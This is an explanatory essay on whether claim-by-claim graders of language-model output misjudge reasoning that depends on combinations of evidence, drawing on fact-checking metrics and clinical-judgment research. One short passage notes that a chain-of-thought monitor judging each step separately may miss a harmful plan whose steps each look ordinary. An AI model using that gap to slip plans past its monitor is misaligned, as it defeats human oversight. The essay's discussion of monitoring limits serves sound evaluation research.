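# Do atomic-claim graders undervalue configural and holistic reasoning?

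## What atomic-claim graders do and what configural reasoning is

An atomic-claim grader is a person or computer model that splits a text into short, checkable statements, checks each one separately and combines the verdicts into a score. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, use such graders to measure factual accuracy, to reward answers during training and to examine the reasoning that a model writes down. A holistic grader reads the whole text and gives one overall verdict. Atomic-claim grading suits a text that amounts to a list of facts, but much expert reasoning is different. For example, a doctor may draw a conclusion from several signs that mean little separately. It is an open question whether atomic-claim graders misjudge such reasoning, in which direction, and at what point in the procedure.

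An invented case shows the difficulty. A man of thirty comes off his bicycle, hits his head and arrives at a hospital frightened and in pain. His pulse is 48 beats a minute, which is common in people who race bicycles, as he does. His blood pressure is 175 over 80, and pain and fright push many patients that high. Neither number would alarm anyone by itself. The doctor writes:

> A pulse of 48 is normal for a trained cyclist at rest. Pain and fright can explain a blood pressure of 175 over 80, but they should have raised his pulse too, and it is still 48. After a blow to the head, high blood pressure together with a slow pulse suggests rising pressure inside the skull, so he needs a scan now.

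The argument depends on a conflict between two innocent explanations. If pain explains the blood pressure, the pulse should be fast, but it is slow.

### Splitting, checking and combining

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that most later graders follow. It tested its method on short biographies written by LLMs, using Wikipedia as the source of truth. The method has three stages.

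In the splitting stage, an LLM receives each sentence with an instruction to break it into "independent facts", along with some worked examples. Applied to the doctor's note, this might give:

1. The patient's pulse is 48.
2. A pulse of 48 is normal for a trained cyclist at rest.
3. The patient's blood pressure is 175 over 80.
4. Pain and fright can raise blood pressure that far.
5. Pain and fright raise the pulse.
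6. The patient has had a blow to the head.
7. After a blow to the head, high blood pressure together with a slow pulse suggests rising pressure inside the skull.
8. The patient needs a scan now.

Claim 7 contains the doctor's insight only because this splitter left a long sentence whole. A splitter designed to produce the smallest possible units would divide it into "high blood pressure suggests rising pressure inside the skull" and "a slow pulse suggests rising pressure inside the skull". Both are poor medical reasoning. Even the coarser split loses the "but".

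In the checking stage, FActScore's automated version retrieves passages from the trusted source, gives them to an LLM with one claim, and prompts it to judge whether the claim is true or false. The other claims don't affect the verdict. For the doctor's note, the sources would be the patient's chart and a medical textbook.

The combining stage is an average. For an answer $y$ with a list of claims $A_y$, the score is

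$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{1}[\text{the source supports } a],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a supported claim and 0 for any other. A model's FActScore is the mean of $f(y)$ over the prompts that it answers. This is additive aggregation: every claim has the same weight, and a true claim offsets a false one. The main alternative is conjunctive aggregation, which gives credit to a group of claims only when all of them hold.

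Suppose the checker makes no mistakes. The note scores eight out of eight if claim 7 stays whole, but seven out of nine, or 78%, if claim 7 is split in two. A careless colleague writes only that the pulse is normal for a trained cyclist at rest, that pain and fright can explain the blood pressure, and that the man can go home. That note yields claims 1 to 4, all true, and one false claim about going home. It scores four out of five, or 80%, which is higher than the first note's score with claim 7 split, even though following the colleague's note could kill the patient. This example illustrates a mechanism but isn't evidence of how often real graders behave this way.

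Min and colleagues never offered the method for this kind of text. They stated three assumptions: nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies because they roughly meet all three, and warned against using the score where facts are "more nuanced, open-ended, and debatable". They also said that the score measures precision (how much of what an answer states is right), not recall (how much of what it should have stated is there). Their example is an accurate biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she got back into the line of succession and became queen.

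Even in biographies, some claims depended on others. The human annotators used the label "irrelevant" partly for facts that depended on an earlier unsupported statement. The automated checker can only label a fact true or false.

### What later graders changed

Most of the later work tries to restore the context that splitting removes. According to *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026), the grader SAFE replaces pronouns with the names they stand for, VeriScore keeps modifiers of time and place attached to the claim, and Molecular Facts adds just enough detail to identify the person or thing being discussed. SAFE and VeriScore also estimate recall by setting the number of facts a good answer should contain.

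Each repair has a drawback. Take the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." Strict splitting separates the number from the year and the exclusion. If everything is kept together, one wrong year makes the whole claim count as wrong. Liu and colleagues record a core statement and attach qualifiers to it, including causal ones, so that the checker sees the whole claim but can mark a single qualifier wrong. The core and each qualifier then count as separate units in an average. This would only partly solve the problem in the cyclist example, because the checker would see the slow pulse beside the high blood pressure, but the score would still be a sum over parts.

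Other recent designs take opposite approaches to this point. The pipeline in *CREDENCE* (2026) parses each claim's grammar to test whether it is atomic, and a claim with an adverbial clause fails. "A slow pulse is alarming when blood pressure is high" contains one, so it would fail as written. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has the splitter identify the relationships in a sentence before dividing it, and a separate checklist then tests whether the resulting claims encode those relationships correctly. A grader of that kind is much more likely to keep claim 7.

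In practice, splitters lose little on encyclopedic text. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) describes a check in which two of its researchers reviewed 410 claims that an LLM had split out of 15 answers. They found that 409 were faithful to the original, 13 made no sense without their surroundings, and three claims had been left out. However, the answers were biographies and similar factual descriptions, where few sentences depend on a "but" or a "together with".

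The choice of splitter still matters a great deal. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, ran several splitters over the same LLM-written biographies. On average, one splitter produced 20.0 claims per biography that the original text supported, and another produced 42.3. The FActScores also differed. The splitter with the highest count follows Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, the theory that the simplest facts are properties of individual things or relations between them, and it splits each sentence into claims about one or two things. The claim "These two findings together suggest that condition" relates three things, two findings and a condition, so it fits this scheme only if the splitter treats the two findings as a single thing.

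### Why split at all

A single true-or-false verdict gives a reader very little information about a long answer. Min and colleagues found that 40% of individual sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported facts. If every fact must be right, an answer with two thirds of its facts right scores zero, the same as one with a tenth right, whereas splitting the answers into separate facts and grading each one gives them different scores.

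Splitting a text into claims also makes the checker's job easier and its mistakes easier to find. Wanner and colleagues point out that a small claim makes it simpler to look up the relevant source, and that claim-level verdicts show which part of a text departs from the evidence. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, counts the list of claims, the separate decisions and the audit trail as useful regardless of whether the final label is right. In the case of the cyclist's note, a doctor who objects to the score of 78% can look at the two halves of claim 7 and see what went wrong, but if a holistic grader gave only the score, the doctor would have no specific judgment to correct.

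These advantages explain why the same procedure has spread well beyond fact-checking, into three practices in particular.

A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, that a grader uses to mark an answer. Developers use the combined marks to compare models and, increasingly, as the reward in training. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) reserves "atomic" for rubrics in which every criterion is a minimal yes-or-no question.

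Process supervision means training or selecting models by grading their reasoning steps as well as, or instead of, the final answer. The steps come from the trace, the chain of thought a model writes before or with its answer. The grader is often a process reward model (PRM), which is trained to score such steps. The aim is to catch a model that reaches a correct answer through faulty logic.

In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or a second model reads the trace for signs that the first model is deceiving its users or planning something harmful. The monitor can judge each step separately or the trace as a whole. Judging each step separately may miss a harmful plan whose steps each look ordinary.

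### Configural reasoning and holistic judgment

Psychologists who study experts call reasoning like the doctor's configural, which means that the meaning or weight of one piece of evidence depends on the others. *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) contrasts it with the simplest model of a clinician, a weighted sum, in which each item of information shifts the judgment by a fixed amount regardless of the others. An interaction is the part of a joint effect that the sum of the separate effects does not explain.

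An interaction can be put fully into words. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) had a stockbroker rate imaginary companies, then asked why a high dividend counted in a company's favor when its profit margin was falling but against it when the margin was rising. The broker explained that a good dividend makes up for a poor outlook when profits are falling, but that when profits are rising, a promising company usually keeps its money for growth, so a generous dividend suggests its prospects are not so good. *Testing the validity and reliability of the Matching Familiar Figures Test-2021* describes an experiment that supplied the interactions in advance. Participants rated possible employers for a friend whose written guidelines stated how certain job features combine, and the researchers counted applying those combinations as configural processing.

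Holistic judgment, by contrast, produces a gestalt, an overall judgment of a case formed without an explicit scoring rule and often not fully put into words. Slovic retells a story about a radiologist, famous for diagnostic skill, who had to explain why a shadow on an X-ray was a secondary tumor and replied, "Because it looks like it!" The philosopher Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, thought this kind of knowledge was everywhere, in recognizing a disease as much as a face. We rely on many small clues while attending to the whole, and we cannot list them. Polanyi added that a clue looks different once someone isolates it, because it has then stopped working as a clue. But he also held that taking a whole apart deepens our understanding of it, provided that we put the parts back together afterwards. An atomic-claim grader takes the whole apart, and whether it puts the parts back together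 depends on its combining stage.

Configural reasoning and overall verdicts often occur together and are easy to confuse. The broker's reasoning was configural and fully stated, so configural reasoning doesn't need an overall verdict to express it. An overall verdict like the radiologist's "it looks like it" doesn't prove that the reasoning was configural, because the radiologist may have weighed a subtle pattern or simply added up five familiar signs without noticing.

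The difference matters because a grader can fail on each for a different reason. When a doctor writes out how two findings combine, the text contains everything the grader needs. If the score is wrong, the grader lost the connection when splitting the text into claims, ignored it when checking them or diluted it when combining the results, and a better grader could avoid all of these errors. When a doctor writes only "this looks like a bleed", the text omits the grounds for that judgment. An atomic-claim grader finds one claim and no support for it. A holistic grader that sees only the same sentence has no more information, though it may be more likely to credit a confident expert. The scan itself, or the doctor's record in earlier cases, would help.

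### Three errors under one word

The claim that graders "undervalue" combined reasoning can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A grader may score good combined reasoning too low, as happened to the careful doctor when the splitter cut claim 7 in two. The closest measurement is in *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024), which graded one set of LLM-written biographies in several ways. The average score was 33.0% when the checker had only the bare claims, and 41.5% when it also had the sentence each claim came from. Claims do seem to lose some credit when they are graded in isolation. However, much of the gap could come from unresolved pronouns ("He was a director" is hard to verify without knowing who "he" is), and the higher score isn't necessarily more accurate.

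A grader may also score a bad combination of true claims too high, as with the careless colleague's note. There is direct evidence of this, though from a simpler kind of text. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) showed that LLMs sometimes merge facts about different people who share a name. Each fact is true of someone, but the paragraph describes a person who does not exist. FActScore passes the facts one by one and overrates the paragraph. With a corrected metric that accounts for the ambiguity, the scores of four widely used open models fell by more than 10%. Merging two namesakes is a cruder error than misreading two vital signs, but in both cases the falsehood comes from how the claims are combined, which the grader never checks.

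The remaining error arises in training. A model adjusts to whatever earns reward, so a grader can do harm even if it never ranks two finished answers in the wrong order. Deleting claim 7 from the careful note leaves seven true claims out of seven, so the score is still 100%. A precision score therefore gives the model no reason to work out what the two findings mean together, and some reason to avoid it, since a bold inference is the claim most likely to fail the check. Zhang makes the underlying point that splitting an answer into its own claims doesn't produce a list of what the answer left out.

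Rubrics with a fixed list of criteria avoid that problem, because an answer loses points for each missing item. They can still give too little credit for connecting the items. If three equally weighted criteria reward noticing the pulse, noticing the blood pressure and linking the two, a model can earn two thirds of the credit without making the link. Chen and colleagues describe a related fault in rubrics where one criterion is a precondition for another. A flat weighted sum gives credit for the second criterion even when the answer fails the first.

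The remedies can conflict. Under conjunctive aggregation, the careless note would no longer score 80%, but a mostly sound answer with one slip would score zero. Some cases don't need a new grading method. Claim 7, left whole, is a good atomic claim, since a checker with a textbook can confirm it without reading the rest of the note. A rubric author who knows the danger sign in advance can write a single criterion for the pair. The difficulty is with combinations that nobody thought to list. How well a sum of separate verdicts can grade answers without criteria for those combinations is partly a question of algebra.

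## When independent scores can add up to the right verdict

A sum of separate verdicts estimates how good an answer is from the claims the answer gets right. Statisticians have long studied sums of this kind, mostly using signs of disease to assess patients rather than claims to assess answers, and the algebra is the same for both.

Take two cues, pieces of evidence that are either present or absent, and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ equal 1 when the cue is present and 0 when it is absent. An additive model predicts the outcome as

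$$\hat y=b_0+b_1x_1+b_2x_2.$$

The first cue moves the prediction by $b_1$ regardless of the second. A model with an interaction term adds a product:

$$\hat y=b_0+b_1x_1+b_2x_2+b_{12}x_1x_2.$$

The product equals 1 only when both cues are present, so $b_{12}$ is what the two cues together add beyond their separate contributions. For a two-by-two table of risks, *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives it as $p_{11}-p_{10}-p_{01}+p_{00}$, where the subscripts show whether each cue is present (1) or absent (0). If $b_{12}$ is zero, the additive model fits the table perfectly.

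### Two tables of risk

Suppose a quarter of patients have both cues, a quarter have neither, a quarter have only the first, and a quarter have only the second. For one disease, the risk is 45% when both cues are present and 5% otherwise. For another, the risk is 45% when exactly one cue is present and 5% otherwise. The table gives the true risks and the predictions of the additive model that minimizes squared error.

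| Cues present | Both needed: true risk | Both needed: additive fit | Exactly one: true risk | Exactly one: additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | −5% | 5% | 25% |
| First only | 5% | 15% | 45% | 25% |
| Second only | 5% | 15% | 45% | 25% |
| Both | 45% | 35% | 5% | 25% |

When both cues are needed, the average risk is 15%. Patients with the first cue average 25% and patients without it average 5%, so the cue appears to shift the risk 10 points either way from the average. The same is true of the second cue. Adding these shifts to the average gives predicted risks of −5% for patients with neither cue, 15% for those with only one and 35% for those with both. The separate effects explain two thirds of the variance in risk between the four groups, even though neither cue changes the risk without the other.

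Explaining two thirds of the variance corresponds to a correlation of 0.82, which would please many researchers. Birnbaum (1973) warned against reading much into high correlations, because a wrong model can also produce them. The negative predicted risk shows that this model is wrong. But a doctor who scanned every patient with a predicted risk above 25% would still scan exactly the right people. With a 10% cutoff, the doctor would also scan everyone with a single cue, whose true risk is 5%.

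When the outcome depends on whether exactly one of the two cues is present, the additive model explains none of the variance. Patients average 25% with or without the first cue, and the same is true of the second.

The same pattern can occur in a rubric. Suppose either of two blood thinners would treat a patient, but taking both could cause a dangerous bleed. A good answer recommends exactly one. If the rubric has one criterion for each drug, no choice of weights will pass only the good answers. Recommending neither drug must score below the pass mark, and recommending either one alone must score above it. The score for recommending both is the sum of the two single-drug scores minus the score for neither, so it must also be above the pass mark.

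Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, says that linear models work well when each cue has a "conditionally monotone" relationship with the outcome. This means that the cues can be scaled so that more of each predicts more of the outcome, whatever the values of the others. The true relationship need not be linear. The case where both cues are needed meets this condition, because an extra cue never lowers the risk, so the sum at least puts the highest-risk patients on top. The blood thinners violate it, since the second drug is good or bad depending on whether the patient is already taking the first. Ganzach, in *Misleading interactions*, calls this a cross-over interaction and distinguishes it from interactions in which one cue only strengthens or weakens the effect of another.

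Exam scoring raises the same issue. Osburn and Lubin (1957) showed in *The Use of Configural Analysis for the Evaluation of Test Scoring Methods* that a total score has the best possible validity only if the average outcomes for different answer patterns meet certain conditions.

How often each combination occurs also matters a great deal. Suppose that in the exactly-one disease each cue occurs independently in one patient in ten. Most people with a cue have only that cue, so each cue looks like a strong warning sign, and the separate effects now explain 78% of the variance. The additive fit gives patients with both cues a risk of about 70%, but their true risk is 5%. Only one patient in a hundred has both cues, so this error barely affects the overall fit. A grader could likewise agree well with experts over a large set of ordinary answers and be badly wrong on the few where the combination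 determines the right verdict.

### A cue that is worthless alone

Edgell, Harbison and colleagues give an example between these extremes in *The Utilization of Configural Indicators in Decision Making*. Two strains of flu are equally common, and a doctor has two test results, each of which can be 1 or 2. The first test alone is moderately useful, because a result of 1 means a 70% chance of strain one and a result of 2 means a 30% chance. The second test alone is useless, because the chance of strain one is 50% whatever the result.

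The second test changes how informative the first one is. When the second result is 1, the first test puts the probability of a given strain at 90% or 10%, but when the second result is 2, the first test leaves it at 50%. An additive score gives the second test a weight of zero, so it gives a probability of 70% or 30% whatever the second result is.

The additive score still never favors the less likely strain. When the first test is informative, the score favors the right strain, and when the test is no better than a coin toss, the two strains are equally likely. But the score gives 70% confidence in both cases, when it should give 90% in the first and 50% in the second. That error matters if the doctor has to decide whether to order another test.

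Edgell and colleagues then add a third cue, which shows which of the other two tests to trust. When it has one value, the first test separates the strains 90 to 10 and the second is uninformative, and the roles swap when it has the other. A sum gives the right answer when the two tests agree. They disagree in half of all cases, and then the sum comes out at 50%, although anyone who looks at the third cue can be 90% sure of the strain. Someone writing a rubric to score each cue's effect on the diagnosis separately would have no reason to include the third cue.

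### Findings that overlap

Whether two cues interact depends partly on the scale used to measure risk. If the risk is 1% with neither cue, 5% with either alone and 25% with both, the pair adds 16 points beyond the separate effects. But each cue multiplies the risk by five, so there is no interaction on a ratio scale. *Measuring additive interaction using odds ratios* calls statistical interaction a "model-dependent concept". Rescaling would not remove the interaction from either of the earlier tables, because a cue that has no effect until another is present, or that reverses its effect, does so on any scale that keeps the risks in order.

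For weighing evidence, the natural scale is the logarithm of the odds. A finding's likelihood ratio is the number of times more common it is among people with a disease than among people without it. Suppose that the odds of disease are 1 to 9, or 10%, and that a patient has two findings with a likelihood ratio of 5 each. If the findings are independent given the diagnosis, the ratios multiply:

$$\frac19\times5\times5=\frac{25}{9},$$

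which is a probability of about 74%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In this situation a sum of separate scores is exactly the right calculation.

"Independent given the diagnosis" means that among people who have the disease, knowing whether one finding is present doesn't help predict whether the other is, and the same is true among people who don't have it. Salinas and Stanford (2024) show in *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* that, under this condition, one can combine findings by knowing only how each relates to the disease, without collecting data on all of them together. They also show that if each finding shifts the probability only slightly, the shifts roughly add. In their example, the starting probability is 40% and either of two findings alone would raise it to 60%. The exact probability given both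 findings is 77%, while simple addition gives 80%.

Now suppose that the second finding repeats the first, as when two instruments measure the same thing. The second finding then adds no evidence, so the odds are 5 to 9 and the probability of disease is about 36%. A grader that scores each finding separately still arrives at 74%, so it overvalues the evidence and wrongly concludes that disease is more likely than not.

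The error can also go the other way. Suppose that each of two findings occurs in half of sick people and half of healthy people, so that each has a likelihood ratio of 1, but that they occur together in 45% of the sick and only 5% of the healthy. The pair then has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the probability of sickness from 10% to 50%, while a sum of separate scores leaves it at 10%. Adding scores therefore undervalues combined evidence when the information lies in the findings occurring together, but overvalues it when the findings overlap.

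Medical findings often overlap. Pain, swelling and redness at the knee are largely three signs of one inflammation, as *A Novel Bayesian General Medical Diagnostic Assistant Achieves Superior Accuracy* points out, but a slipped disc in the lower back can cause the pain without the other two. How far the signs overlap therefore depends on the disease. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same difficulty with repeated tests. If two tests are dependent, the accuracy of the second changes with the result of the first, so no fixed weight for the second is right. *Honey authenticity*, which deals with laboratory evidence that honey is mislabelled, offers a cautious fix. Three independent findings, each with a ratio of 5, multiply to 125, but if two findings are strongly correlated, the analyst should count only one of them.

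Atomic-claim graders have some protection against repetition. The pipeline in *CREDENCE* checks for claims whose numerical representations are nearly identical, which should catch one fact stated twice in similar words. It would not catch two differently worded facts that carry the same evidence, such as swelling and redness in the same knee.

A program that ignores overlap between cues can be badly wrong about probabilities and still choose correctly. Domingos and Pazzani (1997) found this in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, which studied a program that treats every cue as independent given the answer. If the true probability of a class is 51% and the program estimates 99%, it still picks the right class.

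They work through a case with two equally likely classes, in which the program counts one cue twice and a second cue once. Suppose the duplicated cue alone gives the first class a 60% chance. The correct rule switches to the other class when the second cue alone gives the first class less than a 40% chance. The double-counting program switches at about 31%, so the two disagree only between those thresholds. Over all possible strengths of the two cues, they disagree in about a tenth of the range.

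On 28 data sets, many with strongly dependent cues, the program was more accurate than a standard decision-tree learner on 19 and less accurate on 9, although decision trees can use combinations of cues. The amount of dependence barely predicted which would do better. The program trailed the decision trees most on chess endgames, where it got 88.0% correct and they got 99.2%. Domingos and Pazzani also proved that the program always learns rules of the form "all of these must hold", but that it must get some cases wrong when no weighted sum can separate the classes, as with the blood thinners.

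This supports using an additive score to choose between two options, but gives less support to uses that depend on the size of the score, such as a training reward.

### Relations can be claims too

A defender of atomic-claim grading can accept all of this and still object that nothing stops a grader from treating a relation as a claim. "These two findings together mean X" is a sentence, and a checker can look it up. In the algebra, this amounts to adding a third cue, $x_3=x_1x_2$, with its own weight. The risk when both cues are needed is then exactly

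$$5+40x_3,$$

and the risk when exactly one is needed is

$$5+40x_1+40x_2-80x_3.$$

Both are plain sums. A sum can represent any table of risks for any number of yes/no cues, provided it has a term for every combination that matters. The cyclist's doctor wrote such a term as claim 7. For the blood thinners, adding the single criterion "recommends exactly one of the two drugs" fixes the rubric.

This objection seems to me to defeat any argument that atomic-claim graders are unable to value configural reasoning in principle.

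 It leaves practical limits, and they are considerable.

One difficulty is the number of possible combinations. Ten cues form 45 pairs, 120 triples, and 1,013 groups of two or more in all. Most of these don't matter, but someone who writes a rubric in advance has to guess which ones do. A grader that splits a finished answer has an easier task, because whoever wrote the answer has already picked out the combinations.

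That grader depends on a splitter that keeps the relation intact, and the instructions for splitters often conflict. The prompt in *A Graph-based Verification Framework for Fact-Checking* (2025) instructs the model to separate if/then statements and also to maintain causal relationships. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) argues that fully atomic facts are the wrong unit, but adds back only what each claim needs to make sense alone. That may not preserve a connection between two findings, since each finding makes sense without the other.

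Quality checks on how a sentence is split into claims catch some losses of meaning and miss others. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* requires that the original sentence entail every claim taken from it. "High blood pressure together with a slow pulse suggests rising pressure inside the skull" does not entail that a slow pulse alone suggests it, so a careful check would reject a split that includes that claim. But "The pulse is slow and the blood pressure is high, so he needs a scan" does entail three separate claims about the pulse, the blood pressure and the scan. A split into those claims would pass, even though it drops the inference expressed by "so". A coverage check would notice the loss only if it counted the inference as one of the facts. The coverage measure in CREDENCE counts the entities that survive the split, so it would not detect a missing inference.

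Splitting is also harder when related facts are far apart. The splitter in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* receives the question, one target sentence and two sentences on either side. If a doctor reports the pulse in the opening paragraph and the blood pressure much later, and then writes "taken together, these are alarming", the splitter may be unable to identify what "these" refers to. It is instructed in that case to report that it can't make the sentence self-contained. *ElementCheck* (2026) partly avoids this problem by starting with whole sentences and dividing them further only when a claim is hard to verify, but a relation that runs across several paragraphs still extends beyond any one sentence.

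Even when splitting an answer into claims preserves a relation between facts, the grader also needs a source that covers that relation. A textbook will confirm a well-known pair of danger signs, but it is unlikely to discuss whether pain can explain this cyclist's blood pressure given his training and pulse. To check that, a grader has to reason from several facts at once, which splitting was supposed to make unnecessary.

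Finally, the reasoner must have stated the relation. If a doctor writes only "this looks like a bleed", a splitter has no relation to keep.

### Where each failure enters

One can locate a grader's failure by giving it a good text and a bad one and finding the stage where it stops distinguishing between them.

If two texts with different reasoning produce the same list of claims, the fault is in the splitting. "The pulse is slow and the blood pressure is high, so he needs a scan" and "He needs a scan; the pulse is slow and the blood pressure is high" can yield identical lists, although only the first gives a reason for the scan. Every later stage then receives the same input for both and must return the same score, apart from random variation. A stricter rule for combining the claim scores doesn't help. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* counts a sentence as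 supported only if all its claims are, but the link expressed by "so" is no longer among those claims.

If the lists differ but the verdicts are the same, the error comes from checking each claim in isolation. The merged biographies that Chiang and Lee studied are an example, because a checker can find the contradiction only by reading the claims together. Overlapping evidence causes a similar problem. A checker can confirm that a knee is swollen and that it is red without assessing how much the redness adds to the evidence from the swelling.

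If the individual verdicts distinguish a good answer from a bad one but the total score does not, the problem is how the verdicts are combined. With one criterion for each blood thinner, the verdicts show that an answer recommended both drugs, but their sum doesn't reflect the danger of taking them together. *Theory and Configurality in Clinical Judgments of Expert and Novice Psychologists* (Ganzach, 1997) gives a milder example of two psychiatric patients with the same average on two tests. One has two moderate scores, and the other has one severe score and one low one. A clinician who gives extra weight to the worst sign would judge the second patient to be more ill. Using a minimum or a product instead of a sum changes which patterns the score can distinguish.

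Weighting the claims is also part of the combining stage. Suppose the splitter keeps claim 7 whole, the checker has the right textbook, and the doctor gets the relation wrong. The note then scores seven out of eight, or 88%, even though the whole case for a scan depends on that claim. Giving claim 7 more weight would fix this, but someone has to know which claim the argument depends on, and the verdicts alone don't show that.

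How much this matters in practice depends on whether real problems are more often like the blood thinners, where adding fails completely, or like the disease that needs both cues, where adding gets the order roughly right. We can't settle that with algebra, but psychologists have spent decades looking for such combinations in the judgments of working experts.

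## Whether experts' judgments depend on combinations of cues

Experts generally say that they read each piece of evidence in light of the others. Psychologists have tested this by having professionals judge long series of cases and then checking whether the judgments depended on combinations of cues. They had reason not to rely on interviews, since an expert's list of considerations, as Slovic warned, "may not accurately represent what the expert is really doing". For many kinds of clinical decision, a weighted sum of the cues predicted an expert's judgments about as well as the expert's own repeated judgments would.

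### Finding a combination in a set of ratings

The main tool is analysis of variance. A researcher invents cases that cover the possible combinations of a few cues, and the expert rates them all. Suppose a doctor rates the danger to four patients with head injuries on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings are 10 for the patient with normal pulse and blood pressure, 20 for the one with only a slow pulse, 20 for the one with only high blood pressure, and 90 for the one with both.

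A slow pulse adds 10 points when the blood pressure is normal and 70 when it is high, so its average effect, called its main effect, is 40. Blood pressure also has a main effect of 40. The interaction is half the difference between 70 and 10, which is 30. It would be zero if the doctor simply added the effects of the two signs. Each effect's share of the variance is proportional to its square, so the shares are in the ratio 1,600 to 1,600 to 900. In this analysis, the two signs separately account for 78% of the variance and their combination for 22%, even though this doctor hardly reacts to either sign alone.

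Hoffman, Slovic and Rorer introduced this method to the study of judgment in 1968. They had radiologists judge from X-ray signs whether stomach ulcers were malignant. According to Slovic, the radiologists used signs configurally in many instances, but a linear combination of the signs predicted most of the variation in their diagnoses. Brown and Solomon (1989), in *Configural Information Processing in Audit Evidence Evaluation*, put the share of variance due to all interactions at about 10%, one of the highest figures in psychological research until then.

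Slovic found a similar result with two stockbrokers. One named the 11 facts he would need, at a minimum, to recommend a stock, and agreed that each could take just two values, such as "up" or "down". That allows 2,048 possible companies, from which Slovic chose a balanced set of 128. Each broker spent nine or ten hours rating them on a nine-point scale. The broker who chose the facts had recruited the other as someone with a similar approach, but their ratings correlated at only 0.32. For the first broker, separate effects explained 72% of the variance and interactions 7%. For the second, the figures were 80% and 5%.

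Slovic thought these percentages misleading, because squaring shrinks small effects relative to large ones. When a company's near-term prospects changed from poor to good, the first broker's rating rose by 2.17 points on average, which explained 33% of the variance. His largest interaction moved the ratings by 0.48 points, more than a fifth as much, but explained only 1.7% of the variance, about a twentieth as much. When the sizes of the effects are added up without squaring, interactions make up 27% of the total for the first broker and 19% for the second. Including the separate effect of any cue that takes part in an interaction raises these shares to 36% and 85%. All of these figures describe the same ratings, so a single figure for how configural an expert is depends heavily on how it is calculated.

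The content of the interactions is better evidence. Two interactions appeared in almost the same form in both brokers' ratings, although the brokers disagreed about much else. In one, the meaning of trading volume depended on the price. The first broker explained that when a price falls on low volume, the owners are confident enough to keep their shares, but when it falls on high volume, everyone is selling. Random inconsistency probably wouldn't produce the same sensible pattern twice.

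The method is weak at detecting larger combinations of facts. To use 128 companies instead of 2,048, Slovic had to assume that most combinations of three or more facts made no difference. If a broker was responding to five facts together as a gestalt, the analysis would mostly count that response as error.

### When a model of the clinician does better than the clinician

Experts may use combinations of cues without gaining anything from them. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) tested this with ratings that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected. Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists to rate 861 patients' profiles from least to most psychotic. Each profile consisted of 11 scores from a long questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI). The hospital or clinic that treated each patient had diagnosed either psychosis or neurosis. Meehl chose the task because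 clinical lore held that the difference between psychotic and neurotic profiles was "highly configural in character".

To model each clinician, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to the clinician's ratings, without using the true diagnoses. On average, the clinicians' ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.28 and the models' predictions at 0.31. Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the clinicians they were fitted to. When Goldberg fitted each model to only a tenth of the profiles and tested it on the rest, the model was still more accurate than the clinician in 72% of the comparisons.

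An imitation can outperform the original because people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted clinician may rate the same profile differently on two days, while a formula always gives the same answer. Goldberg set out the trade-off with the lens-model equation, which splits a judge's accuracy $r_a$ into a linear part and a remainder:

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}.$$

Here $R_e$ is the correlation between the diagnoses and the best weighted sum of the scores, and $R_s$ is the correlation between the clinician's ratings and the weighted sum that best imitates them. $G$ is the correlation between the predictions of those two sums. $C$ is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained, so it is positive if the clinician departs from a linear rule in the right direction. The accuracy of the clinician's model is $G R_e$.

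For the typical clinician, $G$ was 0.68, $R_e$ was 0.46, $R_s$ was 0.77 and $C$ was 0.08. The linear part of the clinician's accuracy is then about 0.24 and the remainder about 0.05, for a total of about 0.29. Replacing the clinician with the model removes the 0.05 but raises the linear part to 0.31, because the model is perfectly consistent. The model is more accurate overall because the gain from consistency is larger than the loss of the clinician's extra knowledge. On average, the clinicians' departures from a sum were slightly helpful, so Goldberg's result doesn't show that they were worthless.

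Another of Goldberg's results supports that reading. Averaging all 29 clinicians' ratings of each profile also removes much of the noise, and the averaged ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.35. A linear model of those averages reached 0.33. The model had little inconsistency left to remove, and it lost whatever the clinicians jointly knew that a linear model could not represent. The difference is small, and the model did better in three of the seven groups of patients.

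Dawes showed that the sizes of the weights hardly matter. He and Bernard Corrigan used common sense to fix the direction of each cue and drew the size of its weight at random, 10,000 times for each of five data sets. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with the truth.

| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
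|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Artificial task with ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

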